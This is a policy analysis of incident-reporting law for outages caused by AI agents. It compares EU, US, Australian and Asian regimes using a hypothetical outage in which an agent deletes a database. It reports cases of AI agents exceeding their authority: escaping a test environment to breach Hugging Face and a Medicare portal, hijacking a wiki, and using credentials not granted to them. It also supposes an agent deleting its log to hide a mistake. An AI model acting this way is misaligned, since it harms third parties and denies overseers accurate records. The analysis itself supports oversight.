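A provider unsure whether it must report an outage has some reason to do so anyway. CISA will be able to demand information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Justice Department. Reports will be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and regulators will not be able to use them as evidence in enforcement. Balonis told Poireault that this protection doesn't extend to answers given under subpoena, so a provider that doesn't report and is then subpoenaed would be worse off. The proposal requires operators to keep logs and other records for two years, but only for incidents they report. A provider that doesn't report because it decides the agent had authority could therefore delete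 the agent's log the following week, unless another rule prevented it.

### Where the final rule stands

CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for a final rule and then a May 2026 target. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until December 30. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the text was not public and it was unclear how far CISA had changed the proposal. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, but a cloud provider can report voluntarily.

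CISA held public meetings on the proposal in June 2026. A lapse in government funding had prevented it from holding them in March as planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Stalls Compliance Plans for Cyber Breach Reporting Rule*. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) report that many participants asked CISA not to cover organisations on the basis of size alone. Several thought the threshold was so low that CISA would be flooded with reports of little value. Others objected to the 72-hour deadline and the amount of information due by then. Some worried about the security risk of CISA holding details of many companies' systems and unfixed weaknesses in one place.

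CISA made few commitments. It repeatedly asked participants for specific wording and objective criteria, and it pointed out that operators can send further details after the first report. In Fein and colleagues' account, no participant asked CISA to include accidents or AI agents, and nearly all the requests would make the rule narrower or less demanding. The final rule is therefore unlikely to cover the test outage. CISA also could not easily widen the rule, because the words "without lawful authority" are in the statute and only Congress can remove them.

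Participants also asked for harmonisation, so that one incident would not require several reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may owe reports on the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. CIRCIA exempts operators that already report substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable, provided the two agencies have an agreement to share it. The 2024 proposal didn't identify any existing reporting duty that met these conditions. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

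Harmonising the reporting rules could make agent-caused outages more or less visible to regulators, depending on which definition of an incident the agencies adopt. A shared form would save time, but if banking regulators replaced their definition with CIRCIA's, they would stop receiving the reports of accidents that they get now.

### Banks and their suppliers

The three main federal banking regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) adopted a joint notification rule in 2021 that applies regardless of cause. It defines a "computer-security incident" as an occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. The definition doesn't mention whether the action was authorized. The regulators' examples of reportable events include a failed system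 upgrade or change that causes widespread outages, and an agent's mistake could easily fit that description.

A bank must notify its regulator if the incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, its ability to serve "a material portion of its customer base". Threats to a major business line or to US financial stability also count. The bank must give notice within 36 hours of deciding that the incident qualifies. If the bank in the test outage decided this at 12:30 on Monday, its deadline would be 00:30 on Wednesday.

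The rule doesn't define a "material portion". Twelve per cent of clients is a substantial share, and being unable to make payments is a serious loss of service. But the outage lasted only two and a half hours, and the regulators' example of an attack that blocks access to accounts suggests a duration of more than four hours. The bank should probably notify, because failing to do so would be harder to defend than sending an unnecessary email.

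The regulators wanted an early alert, so they set no form for the notice and require no information beyond the fact that an incident has occurred. The bank could notify its regulator in one sentence by telephone, and the rule doesn't require a later report on the cause. Under DORA, the same bank would have to give the root causes in a final report. The US regulator would have to ask for them, which its broad powers to examine banks allow it to do.

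The same rule sets a separate duty for companies that provide banks with services covered by the Bank Service Company Act, a 1962 law on work that banks outsource. A provider must tell each affected bank as soon as possible if an incident has materially disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. A managed database that processes payments probably counts, though a cloud company might argue that it sells general computing, not a banking service.

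The database was down for three hours, an hour short of the four-hour test. But the provider has to judge during the outage whether it is likely to last that long. As with NIS2's financial limit, a provider without a tested recovery plan might therefore have to give notice before the outage reached the limit. Even then, it would notify the bank, not the regulator, and would not have to mention that an agent was involved.

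### Listed companies

A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents on a public form. A company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether an incident is material and, if it is, file the form within four business days of that decision.

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as "an unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that jeopardises their confidentiality, integrity or availability. It has interpreted "unauthorized" much more broadly than CISA's examples suggest. When it adopted the rule, it told commenters who had asked about accidents that "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence". Its example was a company that accidentally exposes customer data, which gives outsiders access they shouldn't have. A pure outage doesn't do that, but the SEC's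 statement is general, and its ordinary meaning covers an agent that deletes a live service by mistake.

The two agencies therefore seem to reach opposite results on similar wording, largely because their aims differ. An investor loses the same amount whether an intruder or an agent takes down the database, but CISA can't learn an attacker's methods from an accident. A provider's lawyer could cite the SEC's interpretation in an argument about CIRCIA, but it doesn't bind CISA.

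The test outage would still almost certainly not have to be disclosed, because it isn't material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A loss of €400,000 would not matter to investors in a large cloud company, and two and a half hours of missed payments would probably not matter to investors in the bank. The outage might be material for a small listed company, or if important customers left because of it.

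When an incident is material, the company must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The form doesn't specifically require the cause, so a company might disclose the outage without mentioning the agent. Unlike the other US reports discussed here, though, this one is public, so journalists, customers and shareholders can read it and ask what happened.

The SEC also has a rule, Regulation SCI, that applies whatever the cause of an outage. It requires stock exchanges, clearing houses and some other securities market institutions to notify the SEC promptly when an event disrupts or significantly degrades an important system, unless the effect is minimal. If an agent took down an exchange's trading system, the exchange would have to report it whether or not the agent had permission.

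### Telephone networks

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has the most precise US threshold, although it applies to telephone service and not to cloud computing. A phone company must generally report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 "user minutes", which are the length of the outage in minutes multiplied by the number of users it might affect. An outage that might affect 30,000 users for 30 minutes meets this threshold, and so does one that might affect 5,000 users for three hours. Outages that affect emergency calls have separate thresholds.

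The FCC counts people who lose telephone service, but the test outage affected users of a database. The cloud provider would have to report only if it also ran a phone service and that service failed. If the FCC did count database users, the outage would be 12 times the threshold, because it affected 60,000 users for 180 minutes, or 10.8 million user minutes.

A phone company that depended on the database might have to report instead. Suppose it stored its call-routing records there, and 20,000 customers could not make calls for three hours. That is 3.6 million user minutes, four times the threshold. The FCC's rules cover failures in facilities that a phone company uses as well as those it owns, so the company would not be exempt just because someone else owned the database.

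The FCC's reporting rules apply regardless of what caused the outage. They define an outage as a significant loss of the ability to make and maintain calls because a network has failed or degraded. Most phone companies must send a first notification within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, though internet-based phone services usually have 24 hours. A final report is due within 30 days. The FCC asks for the root cause, but the phone company in this example would know only what its cloud provider had told it. The FCC keeps the reports confidential.

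### The US rules compared

The rules that require outages to be reported whatever their cause mostly apply to the cloud provider's customers. They would not require the provider to tell a federal regulator about the test outage, though its contracts with government agencies might.

| Rule | Cause-neutral? | Covers cloud providers? | Would it catch the test outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | No | Yes, if large or supplying the federal government | Probably not, once the cause is known |
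| Banking rule: duty on banks | Yes | No | Probably: the bank tells its regulator |
| Banking rule: duty on service providers | Yes | Probably, for services that process banks' payments | Only if it seemed likely to last four hours, and then the provider tells the bank |
| SEC disclosure rule | Largely: "unauthorized" includes accidents | Yes, if listed | Almost certainly not, because it isn't material |
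| FCC outage reporting | Yes | Only if they also provide phone service | No, unless a phone company relied on the database |

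## Checking the outage against AI incident laws

Laws written specifically for AI incidents would not require anyone to report the test outage. The EU's AI Act covers disruptions of infrastructure only if they are irreversible, and the database was back in three hours. For most incidents, three US states have set the threshold at deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Most of these laws also place the duty to report on the AI's developer, which may not know that a service has failed.

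### What the AI Act means by a serious incident

The AI Act has two reporting routes. Under Article 73, developers of "high-risk" AI systems report to national authorities. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on those models. (The Act calls developers "providers".)

Under the Act, a failure or other incident involving an AI system is "serious" if it causes any of four harms, even indirectly:

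- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret these words. The test outage clearly involved a malfunction, because the draft's examples include "unexpected system behaviour". It also meets the draft's standard for causation, which is that the harm would not have occurred without the malfunction.

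A developer might still blame the operator for giving the agent too many permissions, since the draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". Under NIS2, that argument affects only how the operator describes the cause, whereas here it could remove the duty to report. The argument is weak, though, because the draft also holds developers responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee. After Cost Explorer and PocketOS, a developer can hardly call excessive permissions unforeseeable.

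The disruption was probably "serious". The draft's examples range from a threat to life to a "disruption in social and economic activities", and the loss of payments for 150,000 people fits the second.

But the test outage was not "irreversible". The draft's criteria are whether someone must rebuild physical infrastructure, whether essential records are lost for good, and whether a critical site such as a power substation will be out of action for years. Nobody lost any data, and the service was running again the same day. If the lost hours counted as irreversible because nobody can go back and make a payment on time, every outage would be irreversible and the word would not exclude any.

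The test therefore depends much more on what can be recovered than on how long the service is down:

| Outcome | Irreversible under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Database restored in three hours, no data lost (the test outage) | No |
| Database down for a week, all data recovered | Probably not |
| Database restored in an hour, a day's payment records lost for good | Probably |
| After two days, nobody knows whether the data can be recovered | Unknown, so the developer should send an initial report |

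The last case could easily arise when an agent deletes a database. PocketOS still didn't know after 30 hours.

Harm to property is no easier to establish. Under the draft, property is seriously damaged if nobody can use it for its intended purpose any more, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. These criteria fit a burnt-out machine better than a deleted database. Even if a database counts as property, most of the provider's €400,000 loss came from the interruption, and customers could use the database again that afternoon.

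### When an agent is a high-risk system

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, which in critical digital infrastructure means those intended as "safety components". *Recital 55*, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, describes these as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the category a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

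The agent in the test outage is almost certainly not a safety component. It repairs and rebuilds databases, and a mistake can take down a service without endangering the building or anyone in it. An agent that ran the fire alarms would be a safety component, and one that ran the cooling might be. However, the classification depends on the developer's intended use. If a developer sells an agent for general operations work and a data centre connects it to the fire alarms, the developer can say it never intended the agent to be a safety component.

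The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the expected start date, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for safety components of infrastructure and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. (The amendment belongs to the same package as the NIS2 changes that legislators are still negotiating.) McCann FitzGerald adds that high-risk systems in use before December 2, 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Such systems used by public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

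Once the rules apply, the deadlines will depend on the harm. The code of practice that accompanies Article 55 uses almost the same ones:

| Harm | Article 73 | Code of practice for Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | 15 days |

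Under Article 73, the developer must also tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The European Commission's draft counts changes to log files as such alterations.

### The exclusion for sectors that NIS2 covers

Even if an agent is high-risk and the damage is permanent, the developer may not have to report the outage. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, Article 73 requires developers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft applies this limit to digital infrastructure, because NIS2 and the EU's directive on critical entities cover that sector. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the draft the same way in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

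Another passage of the draft seems to conflict with this. It says a disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. The two passages are compatible if the event counts as a serious incident but needs no second report, though it is then unclear what the classification achieves. The Commission says it will explain later how the reporting laws fit together.

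The exclusion spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but the NIS2 report comes from the operator and does not have to mention AI. If an agent that manages cooling lets a data centre overheat and ruins the servers, then under the draft's reading the AI authority might receive no report, and the cybersecurity authority might receive one that describes only a cooling failure.

### Article 55 and its code of practice

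Article 55 is more promising for outages, because the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, and it isn't limited to safety components. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. If the agent in the test outage runs on such a model, the model's developer must report any serious incident "without undue delay".

The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does for developers that have signed it. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the outage. The developer doesn't need proof that its model caused the harm, only a reasonably likely link. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

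The test outage does not qualify under the code either, because the code also requires an "irreversible" disruption. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but an agent that uses its own valid credentials has not obviously breached anything. The PocketOS agent comes closer to a breach, because it deleted the database with a credential that nobody had given it.

The test outage might instead count as a near miss under the code, because the damage might have been permanent if the agent had also deleted the backups. But developers have to report patterns of near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident. Otherwise, the AI Office hears of a near miss only if the developer judges that it seriously undermines the model's safety case (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

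If an outage did qualify, the developer would have to file a much more informative report than NIS2 or DORA requires. The report would have to identify the model, set out the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. An explanation such as "access rights set too broadly" would not be enough. The Commission's published template for these reports makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

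### The Hugging Face investigation

The first test of how much a developer must disclose under the AI Act concerns a security breach, not an outage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

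Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the investigation, which also covers Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily provided documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The AI Office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has confirmed that the office sent requests about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

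The two accounts have different implications for other developers. If the AI Office rejected OpenAI's incident report, it has begun to set a minimum standard for what Article 55 reports must contain. If it only found the voluntary documents too thin, it has said little about that standard. A Commission spokesperson's remarks on another OpenAI report, about agents that took over a dormant German wiki, suggest the standard will be demanding. He said that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about planned measures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

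It is also disputed whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach at all. Fischer and Presta note that it caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition. The Commission's guidelines list cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 55 applies once a developer has put a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI did have to report this breach but that developers may not have to report future ones.

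The research exemption would not help the developer in the test outage, because the agent was working on a live service for paying customers. The definition would still be an obstacle, because it leaves developers plenty of room to judge for themselves whether an incident qualifies. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the company had not formally reported an incident known as "RubyGems".

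Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers that judge wrongly. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also be imposed for supplying incomplete information.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says all three define the term identically.

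| Law | In force from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours |

The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury;
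- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The test outage falls far short of the first three, because nobody was hurt and the provider lost €400,000. At €133,000 an hour, the database would have to stay down for more than ten months for the provider's losses to reach €1 billion. Including customers' costs might shorten that time, but a three-hour failure would have to be extraordinarily expensive to reach €1 billion.

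Deception is the only ground that doesn't require actual harm, and the test outage doesn't meet it either. The agent used rights it had been given and hid nothing. Even if it had deleted its own log to conceal the mistake, it would have deceived the operator, not the developer, as the definition requires. The deception would also have to show a higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to infer from one deleted database.

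An outage that injures someone could still fall outside these laws. Suppose an agent with valid credentials takes down an emergency call system, and a caller dies waiting for an ambulance. The developer would have to report the outage if it had lost control of the model. But it could argue that it hadn't, because the agent was using the access it was given to do its assigned job and made a mistake.

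Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets conditions like these without the investigation that a report is meant to prompt. They would require reports of events such as a loss of control even when nobody was harmed. They were writing about the Hugging Face breach, which revealed something new about what models can do, so the case for a lower threshold is probably stronger there than for ordinary outages. Lowering the threshold alone would not achieve much, because these laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

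### Reporting periods in other countries

Elsewhere, few rules on AI incidents set a deadline. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no developer at the frontier, including the EU, the UK, India and South Korea. Ten of them had no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Across the sample, the study found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some kind of reporting, but only six that set a period. Two Indian guidelines allow six hours, a Brazilian rule on generative AI in the courts allows 72, and the other three are EU instruments with graduated deadlines. (The study counts Article 73 as in force, although the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules on which it depends.)

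Most of the others either use words such as "promptly" or leave the period to rules that nobody has written yet. Such a vague deadline makes it much harder to act against a developer that waited three weeks to report. Schwab and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period, because the report never becomes late. That goes a little too far, since a regulator could surely fine a developer that waited a year under Article 55, which says only "without undue delay".

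India and Korea have taken opposite approaches. Korea has passed binding obligations for developers of powerful general-purpose models, but its AI law has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Under voluntary guidelines, Korean financial companies should report "immediately" if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. The guidelines set no time limit in hours and no penalty. India has no comparable AI law and puts no reporting duty on developers. It has added AI to existing arrangements, for example by listing AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report to its national cyber response team within six hours.

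India therefore has the clearer deadline, while Korea's guidelines cover incidents that haven't happened yet. Neither approach clearly covers the test outage. "AI-assisted exploitation" suggests an attack, and two and a half hours of missed payments at one bank probably doesn't threaten the financial system. The financial guidelines would not cover a Korean cloud provider. When the study came out in August 2026, Korea was consulting on a draft rule for operators of high-performance AI that might change that.

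Under existing channels, a serious AI failure may not trigger a duty to report if it causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction. This matters less for outages caused by agents, because a channel built for service failures already covers them, as DORA does for the bank, though it lacks a question about AI.

Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in the sample. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

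### The developer has the duty, but the operator sees the outage

Article 55 and the three state laws put the duty to report on the model's developer. In the test outage, the cloud provider knows within minutes that its database is down, and it has the log of the agent's commands. But if another company developed the model, that company may see only the requests sent to the model, and a request to rebuild a live database can look much like a request to rebuild a test one.

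Article 73 partly solves this problem. An operator that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately tell the developer, and then the authorities. In the European Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the operator can't reach the developer in that time, it takes on the developer's duties. This would work well for outages, but it doesn't cover most operations agents, because they aren't high-risk.

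Article 55 has no equivalent. Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* agree to look for incidents in places such as news reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell customers how to report incidents to them, but the code doesn't require customers to report any. If the cloud provider tells the public that a "configuration error" took down its database, the developer has no reason to suspect that its model was involved, and the two-day period never starts.

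Some companies are both operator and developer, such as Google, which runs a cloud business and builds its own models. If Google's agent took down one of the company's databases, Google would have all the facts and the duty under Article 55, but it still wouldn't have to report a three-hour outage that it had fully repaired.

Many agents involve three companies: a builder makes the agent using a developer's model and sells it to an operator. Under the AI Act, the builder would have the Article 73 duty if the agent were high-risk, and the developer would have the Article 55 duty, but only the operator is certain to know that the outage happened. A full explanation of the outage might need the builder's instructions to the agent, the developer's record of the model's outputs and the operator's log of what the agent did.

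## Deciding whether reporting should be compulsory

An operator that already has to report an outage should also have to state whether an AI agent was involved. Answering would take little effort, and regulators are unlikely to find out unless they ask. A separate duty to report only agent-caused outages is harder to justify, because an operator could avoid it by blaming something else. Voluntary reporting is best suited to near misses, which few people outside the company would otherwise hear about.

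### Four options and their supporters

Legislators could leave the law unchanged, add a question about AI agents to existing outage reports, create a separate duty to report agent-caused outages, or rely on voluntary reports and protect the companies that make them. The choice would affect the cloud provider in the test outage differently in the EU and the US.

| Option | Provider in the EU | Provider in the US |
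|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | Arguably has to report, but can leave out the agent | Probably doesn't have to report |
| Add a question to existing reports | Has to disclose the agent if it reports | No change, because it files no outage report |
| Create a separate duty | Has to report, if it accepts that the agent caused the outage | Has to report, if it accepts that the agent caused the outage |
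| Protect voluntary reports | Can safely tell the authority more than the law requires | Can safely report if it chooses to |

Few people have taken a position on agent-caused outages specifically, so most of the supporters below want something close to one of these options.

Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of large US companies, comes closest to defending the current position in the US. In its comments on CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule, it asked the agency to exclude incidents that someone causes "in good faith but in error", such as a brief service outage caused by an employee's technical mistake. The comment is about people, but the same reasoning would exclude many mistakes by AI agents.

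Support for adding a question is mostly indirect. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could often act on reports of harm from AI without new AI-specific powers, which favours using current reporting channels. CISA has also shown that an agency can change its form without a new law. The new version of its voluntary reporting form, released on November 9, 2026, asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, according to Mascellino. None of those categories fits an agent that deletes a database with valid credentials, but CISA could add a category for such incidents.

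Governments have shown more interest in separate reporting duties for AI, although they have aimed them mainly at developers. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents". Despite the headline, the government has agreed only to consider a duty. Australia had already proposed national standards under which AI companies could have to report "rogue" incidents, as *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) noted in September.

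A White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But no US federal law clearly requires such reports.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting that also covers AI agents and open models, which anyone can download and run. If an operator runs an open model on its own machines, the developer may never learn what the agent did, so a reporting duty would work only if it fell on the operator.

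Protected voluntary reporting has the most organised support. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. The law protects companies from liability when they share such information with the government, but doesn't require them to report incidents. Congress let it expire in October 2025 and revived it temporarily six weeks later (JD Supra, *On the Sixth Day of Data*). A company's lawyers may reasonably hesitate to rely on a protection that can lapse.

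### Late disclosure and disputed causes

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that companies disclose late when disclosure is voluntary. Two cases from 2026 support this, though both were intrusions into other organisations' systems, not outages.

In the first case, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on June 19 and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following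 afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The delay had three parts: 54 days before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, another 29 before it told the agency, and nine more inside the government. A 24-hour deadline like the one in NIS2 would have removed almost all of the 29 days but none of the 54, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. Using the wrong inbox caused part of the nine-day delay, so a law that named the right one might have shortened that too.

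Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, a mistake that staged reporting is designed to prevent.

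Google's delay came from how it judged the incident. In May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, but that Google did not publicly confirm the intrusions until September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google did contact the affected companies.

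Google called the episode "mistaken identity" rather than "misalignment", and an executive said the model had "acted appropriately" because it stopped once it identified its mistake, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). That may describe the model's behaviour fairly, but the companies whose systems it entered would presumably want to know about the episode either way, and so would anyone else using the same testing firm.

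These cases are only partly comparable to outages. An intruder can go unnoticed for months, but customers notice within minutes that a database is down. Operators can't easily hide an outage, but they can leave the agent out of their account or dispute its role, as Amazon did over Cost Explorer. The Google case is a closer comparison because Google had the facts and decided they didn't fall into the category that called for disclosure. The evidence is therefore stronger for requiring operators to answer a question about an outage's cause than for creating a new duty to announce the outage.

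Opponents of compulsory reporting can reply that some companies already disclose incidents voluntarily. Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website while trying to complete a practice form, as Hoefer describes. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face breach and allowed an outside investigation. But when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and some employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). If disclosure is voluntary, a regulator that receives few reports can't tell whether few incidents happened or companies didn't disclose them.

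Compulsory reports can be late too. Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to Australia's privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and 117 of those reports (71%) came 50 or more days after it learned of the breach, according to an audit quoted in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. On that record, the agency was often slower to report its own breaches than OpenAI was to report this one. Australian privacy law tells organisations to notify "as soon as practicable", without a fixed number of hours. The audit is therefore a stronger argument against a vague deadline than against compulsory reporting itself.

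### The same fault at many operators

A fault in an agent that many operators use could take down services at all of them, but no single operator would see enough cases to recognise the pattern.

Suppose 200 operators use the same agent, and each month it has a 1% chance of deleting a live service at each operator. Each operator would expect to see the failure about once in eight years, and would probably treat it as a freak event. Across all 200, it would happen about twice a month. A regulator that received every report, with the agent named, could spot the pattern within a few months.

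No agent is publicly known to have caused the same outage at many operators, so this argument relies on a forecast. But the testing incidents show that the mechanism is real. Irregular confirmed that the security problems behind the Gemini intrusions had also led to similar incidents with other developers' models. Matias and Zhang add that after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became known, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. One company's disclosure gave the others a reason to search their own records.

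The company selling an agent often sees failures across its customers and can fix them faster than any regulator, so a sceptic could argue that compulsory reporting is unnecessary. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its own system without waiting for an authority to tell it to. But a seller doesn't see failures among its rivals' customers, even though their products may run on the same model. It also has more reason to fix a fault quietly than to warn customers about it. Some faults lie in how operators set permissions, which the seller may not consider its responsibility.

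Counting only outages could make a fault in an AI agent look rarer than it is. If 200 operators have given the same agent different permissions, the same error could delete a database at one and do nothing at another. Reports of near misses would help correct this undercount.

### Learning from private post-mortems

After a serious outage, an operator usually investigates what went wrong, but other companies rarely get to read the results. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly argues that current rules for the most powerful models don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of breaches such as the one at Hugging Face produced concrete lessons but left important questions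 open because their scope was limited.

But a confidential report to a regulator doesn't inform outsiders either. Other engineers learned far more from the AWS post-mortem on DynamoDB than they would have from a confidential report. Compulsory reporting might even reduce what companies publish, if lawyers worried about inconsistencies between the public and official accounts advise them to say less.

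Governments can also withhold what they learn. Australia published its review's 18 recommendations on AI-driven incidents but not the findings behind them. For a reporting duty to help other operators, the authority would have to publish lessons from the reports, such as an anonymised summary of how each type of failure happened. NIS2 already provides for anonymised statistics, but an engineer could not work out what to change from "12 outages caused by system failures".

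### Whether existing rules are enough

Opponents of new rules can fairly say that existing rules already cover large outages, whatever the cause. In the test outage, the bank has to report under DORA, and the provider arguably has to under NIS2. A separate EU reporting duty would mostly produce second reports about outages regulators already know about.

That is a good objection to a separate duty in the EU, but it doesn't rebut the case for adding a question about AI agents to existing reports, because those reports can leave out the agent's role.

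The objection is weaker in the US, where the cloud provider probably wouldn't have to tell any federal regulator about the outage. The same would be true if a conventional script had deleted the database, so the gap concerns accidents at cloud companies generally. If the US required reports only for outages caused by AI agents, a regulator would hear about an agent's mistake but not an identical mistake by a script, and couldn't tell whether agents were more dangerous than the tools they replaced. It would be better to require large cloud providers to report outages whatever their cause, under a rule similar to the FCC's for phone companies, and to include a question about agents on the form. CISA can't create that duty under CIRCIA, so Congress would probably have to.

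### Technology neutrality and the incentive to deny

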